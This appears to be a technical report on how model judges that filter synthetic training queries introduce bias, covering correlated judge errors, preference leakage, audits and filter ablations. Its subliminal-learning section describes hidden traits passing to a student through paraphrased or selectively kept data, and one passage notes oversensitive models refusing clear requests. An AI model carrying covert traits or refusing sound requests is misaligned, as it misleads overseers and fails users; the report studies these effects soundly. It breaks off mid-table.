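A judge damages the training data when it misses contradictions, which lets bad queries in, and when it rejects sound requests, which leaves gaps. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 travel queries, of which 20% are defective, and the judge catches 70% of the defective queries but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
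|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Defective | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,800 | 2,200 | 10,000 |

The filter reduces the share of defective queries from 20% to 7.7% (600 of 7,800), but 36% of the queries it rejects (800 of 2,200) are sound.

The developer normally sees only the totals in the bottom row, and cannot determine from the acceptance rate alone whether the judge is accurate. A perfect judge would produce the same totals if the generator had written 2,200 defective queries. A judge that rejected 22% of the queries at random would also produce them, but the retained set would be as bad as the original.

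### Bias inside an average rate

A developer who knows that the judge rejects 10% of sound queries may not know which ones it rejects. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 sound queries are of one kind, such as queries in a dialect or about recent products. If the judge rejects 60% of these (240) and about 7% of the others (560), the overall rejection rate is still 10%, but this kind's share of the sound queries falls from 5% before filtering to 2.2% after (160 of 7,200).

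A small check would probably miss this. Among 100 sound queries, about five would be of this kind, and the judge would reject three of them along with seven others. Three rejections could easily be due to chance. The 160 surviving queries are also unlikely to be typical, because if dialect spellings cause the rejections, the queries that pass will tend to have the fewest of them.

False acceptances can also cluster in one type of defect. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 defective queries ask about bus routes that do not exist, and the judge catches only 10% of them because it has no timetable. If it catches 81% of the other defects, it still catches 70% overall. Invented bus routes would then make up 15% of the defects before filtering and 45% (270 of 600) afterward.

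### Filtering as reweighting

Filtering multiplies each kind of query by its chance of acceptance. If kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the generated queries and the judge accepts a fraction $a_k$ of them, its share after filtering is

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,a_k}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

After filtering, a kind of query's share is its original share times its acceptance rate, divided by the overall acceptance rate. If dialect queries make up 5% of sound queries and the judge accepts 40% of them, but 90% of sound queries overall, their share of the accepted sound queries is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 2.2%. If defective queries make up 20% of all queries and the judge accepts 30% of them, but 78% of all queries, their share of the accepted queries is 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.78 = 7.7%. A kind of query's share shrinks whenever its acceptance rate is below average, whatever the reason. Familiarity bias, for example, would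 lower the acceptance rate of unusual phrasing. Filtering also can't add a kind of query that the generator never wrote.

Regenerating rejected queries restores some of the lost share. With up to three independent attempts per query, dialect queries would recover to about 4% of the sound queries. But each replacement has to pass the same judge, so the new versions may contain less dialect than the ones they replace.

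The loss compounds if developers use the trained model to generate the next round of queries. If each round starts with the mix of queries the judge accepted in the previous one, and the acceptance rates stay the same, the share of dialect queries falls from 5% to 2.2%, then to 1.0% and then to 0.4%.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a loop of this kind for a much simpler model, linear regression, which predicts a number $y$ from inputs $x$. Their verifier accepts a synthetic data point if

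$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the verifier's estimate of how $y$ depends on $x$, while $r$ and $\sigma_c$ set how far an accepted point can be from that estimate. One round of filtering can improve the model by removing random errors, but it also pulls the model toward $\theta_c$. After many rounds of retraining on accepted synthetic data, the model ends up at $\theta_c$ even if that estimate is wrong. The tolerance $r$ affects only how fast this happens.

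Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an image generator and a small language model. The result does not apply directly to a pipeline that filters only once, or that uses the same unchanged generator for each dataset. But it suggests that loosening a biased judge's threshold would only delay the problem in a repeated loop.

### Why nobody notices

Few people read the rejected queries. If the judge wrongly rejects a sound query, the filtered dataset looks the same as if the generator had never written it.

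The retained queries are easier to inspect, but they have all passed the judge's filter. In the example above, about eight in every 100 would be defective, and their defects are likely to be the least obvious ones. A reader will notice a hotel request that mentions both three days and five nights, but probably not a fluent question about an invented bus between two real villages.

Running the same judge over the retained queries does little to reveal its errors, because it has already passed every one of those queries. A high average score can therefore reflect the judge's blind spots as well as the quality of the data. The risk is greater when one model has several roles, as GPT-4o did in PiKa.

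The errors become even harder to find if the same judge grades the finished student model. If the developer also filters the test queries with this judge, dialect queries would make up about 2% of a 500-query test, or ten queries. If the student handled 90% of the other queries well but only half of the dialect queries, its overall score would be 89.2% instead of 90%, a drop that few developers would investigate.

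Perspective API is a well-documented parallel. This free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit has scored text for toxicity since 2017 and closes at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. In 29 of them, researchers used it to remove toxic text from training data, and in 61 they used it to evaluate language models.

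The tool made systematic mistakes. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flagged too much African-American English and too much text by or about LGBTQIA+ people, while missing some hate speech against marginalised groups. Filtering with it removed a disproportionate amount of these communities' language. Researchers then used the same tool to grade the trained models, so the grades could not show what was missing. A model that had learned the tool's mistakes could even score well because of them.

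Hartmann and colleagues argue this from the literature and did not measure the whole loop in one model. They count each paper under a single use, so it is unclear how many teams used Perspective for both filtering and grading. Perspective also judged toxicity, not plausibility, and much of the text it filtered was for pre-training, where a model learns to produce the text itself. But the reweighting works the same way in a query filter. Researchers could find Perspective's biases because it was public and widely used. Only one team may use a private judge prompt, so its biases could be harder to discover.

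The Perspective case also shows that a judge can change without notice. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark. A developer who uses a hosted model as a judge could face the same problem if one version filters the data and another grades the student model.

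Some practitioners already worry about this circularity. In *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) interviewed five IBM coworkers while designing EvalAssist, a tool for refining judges' criteria. One warned that using model-written content for both training and evaluation could raise scores without validating anything. Another described synthetic data as a "copy of a copy", in which each step can amplify bias, especially in underrepresented domains. These are the opinions of five people at one company, who were discussing synthetic test data rather than query filters. But when one model generates, rewrites and judges a query, the same biases affect all three steps.

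### When the generator and the judge are related

A judge may also favour a student model because the student learned from a model related to the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied three such relationships: the data generator and the judge are the same model, one inherits from the other through fine-tuning or training on its output, or both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

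In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate student model on each set of answers, starting from models without earlier instruction training. They then compared the students in pairs on two benchmarks, using the three models that had written the answers as judges.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own generator as the judge. For each student, the average of the two judges' win rates is subtracted from the win rate given by its own generator, and the difference is divided by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. If each student had a 60% win rate with its own generator as the judge and 40% with the other judge, the score would be 20%.

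With students based on Mistral 7B, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as generators, the scores were:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

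The effect did not appear in every pair of judges. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. It measures the difference between the two judges, so a low score may not mean that both were fair. If GPT-4o and Llama preferred the same features, each could favour both students and the score would still be near zero.

Style seems to explain part of the bias. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers. But a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable patterns. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the bias score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was also smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

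Li and colleagues studied how judges grade trained models, not how they filter queries, and the models in their study wrote answers to existing prompts. Their finding therefore applies most directly to the last stage of a pipeline, when a judge grades the trained student model. If the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers, it may overrate the student, which makes flaws in the data harder to notice.

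It is less clear how much relatedness affects the filter. The bias could be stronger there because the judge reads the generator's own text instead of a student's imitation of it. But a ten-word hotel query has less room for a recognisable style than a long answer, and a rewriter may remove some of that style. By analogy with the mathematics questions, verdicts on realism are probably more vulnerable than verdicts on logical consistency, such as whether a three-day trip has the right number of nights, because everyday phrasing is a matter of taste.

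The effect of the bias would also depend on the pipeline. If one generator writes every query, the bias would make the judge more lenient. If it reduced the judge's catch rate in the earlier example from 70% to 50%, the share of defective queries in the retained set would rise from 7.7% to 12.2%. The acceptance rate would also rise, from 78% to 82%, which the developer might mistake for an improvement in the generator. If several generators contribute, the bias could instead change how much of the retained set comes from each one. For Toucan, Kimi-K2 judged tasks written by five models, including itself, so any preference for its own style would have given its tasks a larger share.

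### Different models, same mistakes

An unrelated judge avoids these ties, but its errors may still not be independent of the generator's. A generator may invent a plausible bus route because its training data contains many similar routes, and a judge trained on similar data may accept the route for the same reason.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

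When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked an answer as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. In a query filter, the model being graded is the generator.

More recent judges have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The three judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. To show what this costs, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

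$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. The three frontier judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on a task closer to checking consistency, in which they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Measured against the majority of 100 human labels per item, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more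 correlated.

The judges' most common shared mistake was to label sentences as contradictions when people did not. This accounted for 51% of the cases where all nine judges were wrong, although only 16.5% of the items were contradictions. The judges on a consistency panel could therefore all reject a sound query, such as the one about the flight from Tokyo to Honolulu. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent votes.

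People share errors too, but apparently less than language models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

In the 10,000-query example, a second judge would help less if its errors were correlated with the first judge's. In the table, both judges have the same error rates, and the filter keeps only the queries that both accept. The correlation of 0.56 comes from the frontier judges and may not hold for travel queries.

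| | Defective queries kept | Sound queries rejected | Defective share of retained set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 600 | 800 | 7.7% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 180 | 1,520 | 2.7% |
| Two judges, correlation of 0.56 | about 415 | about 1,120 | 5.7% |

If the two judges' errors are correlated, the second judge removes 185 of the remaining defects, compared with 420 for an independent judge. It also rejects fewer additional sound queries, but the sound queries that both judges reject are likely to be of the same kinds. If both judges have trouble with dialect, for instance, their agreement will make those rejections look more justified than they are.

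### Traits that a content filter does not see

Model-written data can also carry traits that a judge would miss even if it read every example correctly. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model instructed to love cats continued lists of numbers, and researchers trained a second model on those lists. The second model then sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, even though the lists contained only numbers.

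Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether this also happens with paraphrases in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, which makes their study the closest to a query rewriter. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded paraphrases that a judge scored 0.95 or lower out of 1 for faithfulness, as well as any that contained words related to the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that had passed.

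They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. This copy chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often, and eagles 11 points more often, than a copy trained on paraphrases by a model without the instruction. The effects for elephants and wolves were two to three points, and the result for owls could have been chance. The preference for dolphins transferred almost as strongly when the sentences insulted dolphins. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers also transferred a preference for tigers through paraphrased instruction data, using Llama 3.1 8B.

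These results do not show that rewriters usually pass on hidden traits, because Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student and tested only animal preferences. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the effect does not appear consistently across models and is most reliable when the teacher and student come from the same model.

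The effect can also depend on small details of the setup. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen model on number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. The trained model named wolves in up to 50% of its answers when tested with the same background instruction used in training, but in only about 13% when tested without one. The effect also disappeared when they updated all the model's weights instead of training a small add-on. They used 10,000 examples per dataset, though, so larger datasets might give a different result.

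Loss masking matters even more for query filters. Gisler and colleagues trained the student to produce the paraphrases, but when queries are masked from the loss, the student doesn't learn to produce them, so it can pick up traits in the rewriter's phrasing only less directly. The concern applies more to model-written answers, user simulators, and training that gives the query some weight in the loss.

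Choosing which examples to keep can also transfer a trait, even if no model with the trait wrote any of them. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with a dataset of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They gave a model an instruction, such as to reply in Spanish, and measured how much the instruction increased the model's preference for the chosen answer in each pair. They then kept only the highest-scoring pairs. The dataset contained no Spanish, but a student trained on the selected pairs replied in Spanish. Unlike the number lists, the selected data transferred the trait across model families.

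Aden-Ali and colleagues explain that most examples have a slight positive or negative correlation with a behaviour that seems unrelated to them. Keeping many examples with a slight positive correlation can have a large combined effect, even though no single example looks unusual.

A judge filter also selects examples, so a slight but consistent preference could in principle add up in the same way. But Aden-Ali and colleagues deliberately selected for the trait, and they compared answers rather than queries. They suggest that selection may work less well on ordinary fine-tuning data, which tends to be less varied. A judge filtering travel queries for plausibility would transfer a trait only by accident, and none of these experiments tested whether that happens.

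## What does the filter do to the trained model?

A direct test of the filter's effect would train two copies of a student model on queries from the same generator, one with the filter and one without, and compare them on real users' requests. Such tests are rare, and none of the studies below does exactly this with a judge of plausibility or consistency. The nearest evidence comes from maths problems, search queries, tool tasks and simulated users.

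### The closest direct test

For *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) had one model generate 150,000 maths problems. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote the solutions and judged whether each problem was solvable. About 70,000 problems passed. *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch* (2024) had introduced the solvability check because some generated questions made no sense.

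The researchers trained the same student model on the filtered and unfiltered problems. They then repeated the comparison with 45,000 problems from each set, so that a difference in size could not affect the result.

| Training problems | Number | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (harder problems) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,000 | 84.8 | 61.1 | 73.0 |
| Judged solvable | 70,000 | 84.1 | 58.2 | 71.2 |
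| Sample of all | 45,000 | 83.4 | 55.8 | 69.6 |
| Sample of those judged solvable | 45,000 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 69.4 |

Filtering lowered the average score by 1.8 points when the student trained on all the remaining problems. When the filtered and unfiltered training sets were the same size, the gap was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The problems that passed the judge were therefore no more useful for training than a random sample. A developer who wanted 150,000 filtered problems would have had to generate about 320,000, probably for no gain.

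The judge may have rejected many sound problems. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that filters like these can remove legitimate problems, especially hard ones. Alternatively, unsolvable problems may do little harm, because their solutions still show the student how to set out an argument. *SPARQ* (2025), a study of synthetic reasoning problems, gives some support to the second explanation. It used a stronger model to check the problems and concluded that training may tolerate a high level of invalid reasoning.

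However, GSM8K and MATH test whether a student can reach a known answer, so a student that had learned to invent answers to unsolvable problems would lose no points for it. Similarly, testing a travel assistant only on trains that run could not show whether filtering out the Reykjavik query had stopped the student from making up timetables.

### Other filters, mixed results

*FineInstructions* compares models of 1.8 billion parameters trained on equal amounts of text, with and without the judging step. The models answered requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of realistic user requests. The model trained on judged data won 61.4% of the comparisons with about 300 billion tokens of training data, but only 46.5% with 23 billion. *FineInstructions* concludes that judging helps overall, but the smaller experiment suggests the opposite on this benchmark.

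The judge in that study scored how well each answer addressed its instruction, and the instructions came from templates based on real people's queries. The gain on the larger dataset therefore probably comes more from better answers than from more plausible requests.

Filters with a narrow purpose have sometimes helped. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model to use a document supplied with each question, and filtered out questions that the model could answer without the document. With 3,000 training examples in each case, the filter raised the score from 17.75% to 19.17%. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) filtered synthetic questions about images. Without the filter, the score fell from 63.3 to 58.8 on one benchmark and from 73.0 to 72.2 on another.

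Filtering can hurt the trained model by removing too much data. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) found that training command-line agents on all 264,207 synthetic examples worked best, and attributes the weaker results of strict filtering to the loss of over half the data. That filter selected examples based on whether the agent had succeeded, not on the quality of the request.

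Filtering can make the trained model worse even when the amount of training data stays the same. *InPars+* (2025) trained search models on 10,000 synthetic queries each, either taken at random or selected from a larger pool. For some generators, the selected queries generally produced worse search models. The paper suggests that the filter may have removed useful training signal. This could happen if the highest-scoring queries resemble one another, so that the search model sees a narrower range.

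A filter can still save money when it doesn't improve the student. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), a judge compared two versions of each answer and kept the examples in which the revised version was better. Training on 4,000 of these worked about as well as training on the full dataset, which was more than twice as large.

### Why a good student does not prove the filter works

Most papers about filtered datasets compare the trained model with the same model before training, or with models trained on other datasets. Neither comparison isolates the filter's effect, because the new data may also have better answers, more varied topics or more examples.

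*SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to use websites and corrects synthetic tasks that ask for things that do not exist. A model that has seen only one page of a shop may invent a task involving an option the shop does not offer. When the agent attempts the task and the page contradicts it, the pipeline rewrites the task to fit the site while staying close to the original aim. It makes two such changes per task on average. An earlier method, Explorer, revises its tasks at every step and changes their aim 8.6 times on average. About 68% of Explorer's attempts ran out of steps, compared with 6% of SynthAgent's.

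Agents trained on SynthAgent's data did better than those trained with the earlier methods. But SynthAgent also explores websites more systematically and removes wasted steps from the recorded attempts, so its overall lead cannot show how much the repaired tasks contributed.

To measure a filter's effect, a developer needs to train a second student on a random sample of the unfiltered queries, equal in size to the retained set and answered by the same model. If the student trained on the retained set does no better than this control, the judge's selection has not helped. The test requests should come from real users, include some that are impossible to fulfill, and not have been filtered by the same judge.

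### Evidence that realism helps

Other research suggests that the goal of a realism filter is worthwhile, though it does not test filters. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several copies of one small assistant in simulated conversations. The copies had the same starting point, scoring guide and judges, and differed only in the simulated user they trained with.

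The simplest simulator was a model told to play a user with a given goal. Another version opened with a real user's first message, and a third received a personality description, such as that of an impatient user. The most realistic simulator was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Suh and colleagues tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from real users, each with a checklist for a good reply.

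| Simulated user in training | Wins against the initial assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (the initial assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model with a real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model with a personality | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The result for real first messages is the most relevant to synthetic queries. The assistant trained with real openings beat the one trained with model-written openings in 55.2% of direct comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The role-playing model's goals already came from real conversations, so replacing its opening message probably changed the wording and the amount of detail more than the subject. The gain from real phrasing was modest, and a rewriter or filter would recover only part of it.

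WildBench may have favoured the fine-tuned simulator because it comes from the same source as that simulator's training data, although the conversations do not overlap. But Suh and colleagues also had 283 people talk to the assistants and choose between them. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the initial assistant. The one trained with the simplest role-playing model won 50.6%, no better than chance, even though its reward had risen during training.

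The fine-tuned simulator's lead over the simplest one was greatest for creative writing, role play and editing, where it satisfied 10 to 13 percentage points more of the checklist. The difference was not significant for maths and coding, so results from maths problems, like those in *FLAMES*, may understate how much realism matters to a travel assistant, which has to work out what a person wants from a short message.

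A larger role-playing model did not close the gap. An assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter role-playing model won 63.3% of comparisons with the initial assistant, while one trained with a fine-tuned simulator of similar size won 75.0%. If the same is true of query generators, using a stronger model will not be enough to make the queries realistic.

### When progress on synthetic data misleads

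In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a month spent trying to train a user simulator on synthetic data for the HumanLM project. They used the same reinforcement-learning method on 10,000 model-written responses and on about 10,000 real ones. The reward measured how closely the simulator's response matched the meaning of the one in the dataset. It rose steadily on the synthetic responses but barely moved on the real ones.

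To find out why, they measured how predictable each kind of response was to another model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini's responses were about as predictable as Qwen's own, while real users' responses covered a much wider and less predictable range. In response to a Reddit post on whether politics and social media ruin people's lives, models agreed or disagreed for a few similar reasons, while some real users mocked the post.

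The reward curves in this comparison show only that synthetic responses were easier to learn, not how the model trained on them would have done with real people. Wu and Khatua expect that it would have done badly, but they were also training a simulator, not an assistant. Still, a developer who tests a student on synthetic queries could mistake learning to handle the generator's habits for learning to handle real users. A judge with a familiarity bias would make this worse, because it would keep the most predictable queries for both training and testing.

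### What the student loses when every request is possible

Real users also ask for impossible things, and a student that never sees such requests has no examples of how to respond to them.

Xu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of this drawback. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on successively larger parts of Toucan, beginning with answerable tasks that had top scores for realism and question quality. The tests included requests with a suitable tool available and requests with none, for which the right response was to call no tool.

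| Training data | No suitable tool | Suitable tool available | Overall tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None from Toucan | 68.46% | 83.33% | 57.69% |
| Answerable single-turn tasks | 46.88% | 72.22% | 60.16% |
| Unsolvable tasks added | 77.85% | 72.22% | 64.74% |

Training on the answerable tasks made the model worse at recognizing when not to call a tool, and it called one in more than half of the cases where it should not have. Its overall score still rose by 2.5 points, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem. Adding deliberately unsolvable tasks more than reversed the decline.

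Xu and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered tasks, so the quality filter may not have caused the drop. The generator already had instructions to write requests that needed tools, and a later rule discarded every example in which the assistant called none. But a filter that removed every impossible request would have a similar effect on the data, because the student would train only on requests that it could fulfil.

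A plausibility filter may also remove requests that are rare but possible. Petrova and Burden (*Pressure Reveals Character*, 2026) built 904 scenarios to test how models behave under pressure, including attempts to manipulate them. People rated 100 of the scenarios on five criteria, from 1 to 5. Plausibility had the lowest average, 3.86, while the importance of AI handling the situation well averaged 4.23. Petrova and Burden explain that some scenarios are deliberate attacks, which are essential for testing but seem less plausible.

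This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they do not give separate scores for the attacks. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.46. If that is the spread between scenarios and it is roughly bell-shaped, requiring a plausibility rating of at least 4 would discard about six in ten of the scenarios. Model judges might give different scores, but a developer who told them to rate plausibility would be asking them to apply the same preference.

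A filter can reject a larger share of real queries than of synthetic ones. In *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025), a filter for search training data kept 28% of human-written queries (56,000 of 200,000) but 48% to 49% of the synthetic queries written for the same purpose. This filter did not judge plausibility, and some of the human queries may have been poorly matched to their documents. Still, the result suggests that a high acceptance rate should not be treated as a sign of realism.

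### Adding impossible requests on purpose

The usual reply to this objection is that a filter should remove accidental defects, and developers should then deliberately add impossible requests with correct answers. The Reykjavik query, for example, would come with an answer that suggests a flight. Developers also control how many such examples the student model is trained on.

Toucan supports this approach for one kind of impossible request. It made the added tasks unsolvable by shuffling the tools, so no judge had to find the defect. A travel company could do the same by removing a route from a copy of its timetable and generating a query about that route.

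Contradictions need more careful filtering. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) trained a small model to detect when a user's new message conflicts with an earlier one. In one example, a user plans a family trip with children and later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. To create such examples, the pipeline lists the conditions the user has already set, generates a new condition that conflicts with one of them, and writes a message that implies it. The pipeline records both conditions, and this record shows where the conflict should be.

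The training set contained 917 hidden conflicts, 676 messages in which the user openly changed their mind, and 894 ordinary messages. Before training, the model recognised 12.6% of the hidden conflicts in a human-labelled test set. After training, it recognised 84.1%, compared with 43.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model without this training.

The trained model performed much worse when its training examples were checked less thoroughly. Normally, a judge compared the two planned conditions with the new message and then with the whole conversation. When the researchers replaced this with a check of the finished conversation alone, the trained model recognised only 24.4% of conflicts, and its F1 score, averaged over the three kinds of message, fell from 81.0% to 59.2%. This is among the most direct evidence that a consistency check can affect a trained model, although the model was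 a conflict detector, not an assistant. It also suggests that a judge needs to see the intended defect as well as the finished text.

The type of contradiction in the training data also mattered. After supervised fine-tuning, the same small model recognised 53.5% of the hidden conflicts when trained on data from a method adapted from ConInstruct, which plants explicit conflicts within one instruction. It recognised 82.2% when trained on data from the new method. Practice with obvious contradictions therefore transferred only partly to subtle ones.

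A student model can also become oversensitive to conflicts. Wang and colleagues trained other models on the same data, and some versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B recognised more than 90% of hidden conflicts but had lower F1 scores than the main model. They were probably finding conflicts in messages that had none. An assistant with this problem would question clear requests or refuse to help.

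Toucan's results show little sign of this problem, but they cannot rule it out. Unsolvable tasks made up about a third of the final training set, and the score on requests with a suitable tool stayed at 72.22% when they were added. However, every score Xu and colleagues report for that test is a multiple of one eighteenth, so the test probably had only 18 items. The earlier fall from 83.33% would then be a difference of two items.

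The right proportion depends on how often real users make impossible requests, and none of these studies measures that. Suppose a student model correctly challenges 90% of impossible requests but also challenges 5% of sound ones. If 2% of 10,000 requests are impossible, it will challenge 180 of those and 490 sound ones. If 20% are impossible, it will challenge 1,800 of those and 400 sound ones. The same behaviour could therefore annoy the users of one product and help the users of another. A team can estimate its own rate by labelling a sample of its logs, but if it has no users yet, it has to guess and adjust later.

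Deliberately adding impossible requests also cannot replace the valid requests that a judge wrongly rejects. A student model may learn to explain that no train runs to Reykjavik but still get no training on requests that are written in dialect or involve small villages or the harpist's hotel room. Those requests are possible, so they need ordinary, helpful answers.

Reusing the rejected queries as examples of impossible requests could make this problem worse. In the earlier example of 10,000 queries, 800 of the 2,200 that the judge rejected were sound. If a developer paired all 2,200 with answers that corrected the user, more than a third of those answers would be wrong, and the student would learn, for example, to tell people that real villages do not exist.

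## How can the judge's errors be measured and reduced?

To find out how often a judge is wrong, a developer has to compare its verdicts with human labels for the same queries. A few hundred labels are enough for a rough estimate, as long as many of them are for queries the judge rejected.

### An audit, step by step

1. Draw a random sample of the retained queries and another of the rejected ones, and shuffle them together.
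2. Have two people label each query separately, following written rules and without seeing the verdict.
3. Count the false acceptances and false rejections for each kind of query, and weight the counts by the size of the group they came from.
4. Revise the prompt, or add another check, to deal with the most common errors.
5. Test the revised filter on newly labelled queries.

Checking only the items a judge accepts can be badly misleading. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a small language model to flag the remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the on-site jobs, so anyone who read only the flagged postings would have thought it very accurate. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. Well-paid jobs tended to have long postings that mentioned remote work only once. In a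 query filter, reading only the retained queries would also hide the false rejections.

People who see a model's verdict tend to follow it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of them with a model's suggestions in view, and the suggestions pulled their labels toward the model's. Scoring the model against those labels raised its F1 score for some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the model's answer only after they had given their own. That order also lets people correct their oversights, but an audit should keep the first labels. If people reconsider only the queries where they disagreed with the judge, any mistakes they share with it will remain, and the judge will look better than it is.

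Labellers also need access to the facts, because without a timetable a person is no better than a judge at recognising an invented bus route. Existing records can be wrong too. Of the postings that Farahat's model seemed to flag by mistake, 86% were remote according to their text, so the error was in the employer's entry.

The weighting in step 3 matters because the two groups differ in size. Suppose a developer audits the 10,000 queries from the earlier example by labelling 200 from each group. The expected results are as follows.

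| | Retained sample | Rejected sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 185 | 73 |
| Defective | 15 | 127 |
| Queries that each label represents | 39 | 11 |

The judge caught about 70% of defective queries when each label is weighted by the number of queries it represents, which is 39 in the retained sample and 11 in the rejected sample. Without the weights, the figure is 89%, or 127 of the 142 defective queries in the two samples. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to estimate a model's accuracy from a partial check.

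Sampling the rejected queries also makes it easier to spot a bias against one kind of query. If the judge rejects 60% of sound queries in dialect, as in the earlier example, about 22 of the 73 wrongly rejected queries will be in dialect, compared with about 4 of the 185 sound ones in the retained sample, a difference a developer would probably notice. Rejections spread evenly across all kinds of query matter less, because replacements are easy to generate.

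The right remedy depends on the error. Checking queries against a timetable will catch more invented bus routes than a better prompt will, while giving the judge examples of plausible queries written in dialect might stop it from rejecting such queries.

A revised prompt can also fit the labelled examples too closely. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 540 examples without seeing the judge's scores, then adjusted the prompt to bring DeepSeek's scores closer to their labels. DeepSeek's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.555 on those examples but only 0.350 on 108 others. Kimi K3 scored 0.71 on both sets with the same prompt, so the researchers chose it instead. A developer who revises the prompt after a test needs newly labelled examples for the next one.

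### Sensitivity, specificity and the true defect rate

Sensitivity is the share of defective queries that the judge rejects, and specificity is the share of sound queries that it accepts. In the 10,000-query example, sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 90%. Papers that count a good answer as the positive result swap the two terms.

The table shows how precisely the 400 labels above would measure these rates if the labels were correct. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

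| | Estimate | Range |
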